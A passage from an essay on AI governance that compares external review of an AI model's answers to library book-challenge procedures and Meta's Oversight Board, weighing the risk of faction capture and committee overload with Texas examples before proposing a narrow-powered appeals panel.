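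The user should then get written reasons and a chance to appeal to people outside the company. Meta's Oversight Board does something like this for social media. It publishes its reasoning, and Meta has agreed to follow its decisions on individual posts. It takes only a tiny share of the cases people send it, and a board for a popular assistant would have to be just as selective. The assistant's board could choose some cases for their seriousness and draw others at random. Picking the answers with the most complaints would reward whichever side organized the biggest campaign. ALA similarly warns school libraries that outside groups can file many challenges at once to force their views on a district.

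### When a faction controls the board

A sceptic could reply that one faction often controls a library board, so copying these boards would only give activists another committee to take over. In Llano County, for example, after people complained about the books, the county commissioners dissolved the library board and put four of the complainants on a new one. One of them, Bonnie Wallace, compiled a list of more than 2,000 titles. Albanese (2026) reports in *The Queue* that in August 2026 Dan Patrick, then the lieutenant governor of Texas, pointed to her list when warning school districts to remove more books. May could argue that the library profession has its own faction problem, since ALA's leaders are well to the left of many towns whose libraries look to it for guidance.

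This is a serious objection to giving a board full control over the books, but a weaker one to the complaints procedure. The Island Trees board overruled its review committee, and in Llano the commissioners ordered the removals themselves. In both cases, the politicians had to override or bypass the ordinary process to remove the books, which left evidence for a lawsuit.

A committee can also fail without being captured, because it has too much to review. A 2025 Texas law gave community members new powers over what school libraries buy, and Fort Worth's school district set up an advisory council under it. Members had to judge lists of hundreds of books every month, and purchases fell behind. In November 2026, after the council's own chair called for it to be dissolved, the school board voted unanimously to do so. The board can still reject books, and residents can still contest them. A committee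 that reviewed an assistant's answers in advance would be overwhelmed even faster, which is another reason to have it review only selected complaints.

Arlington's library draws appeal panel members at random from an advisory board, which makes it harder to pack a panel with allies, though officials could still pack the board. Published minority opinions would let outsiders see when a panel kept siding with one party. Voters can also replace elected officials, as they did when Patrick lost his seat in November. Albanese sees his loss as a sign that Texans are tired of culture wars, although people vote for a lieutenant governor for many reasons.

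Users can't vote out the owner of an AI company, and a faction that took control of reviewing a popular assistant's answers would influence far more people than Llano County's commissioners could. The safest design is probably a panel with narrow powers. It could make the company retest an answer, explain a change and publish the result, but it could not dictate the wording. This would limit the harm a captured panel could do, while letting an honest one require an owner who changed an answer overnight to explain why.
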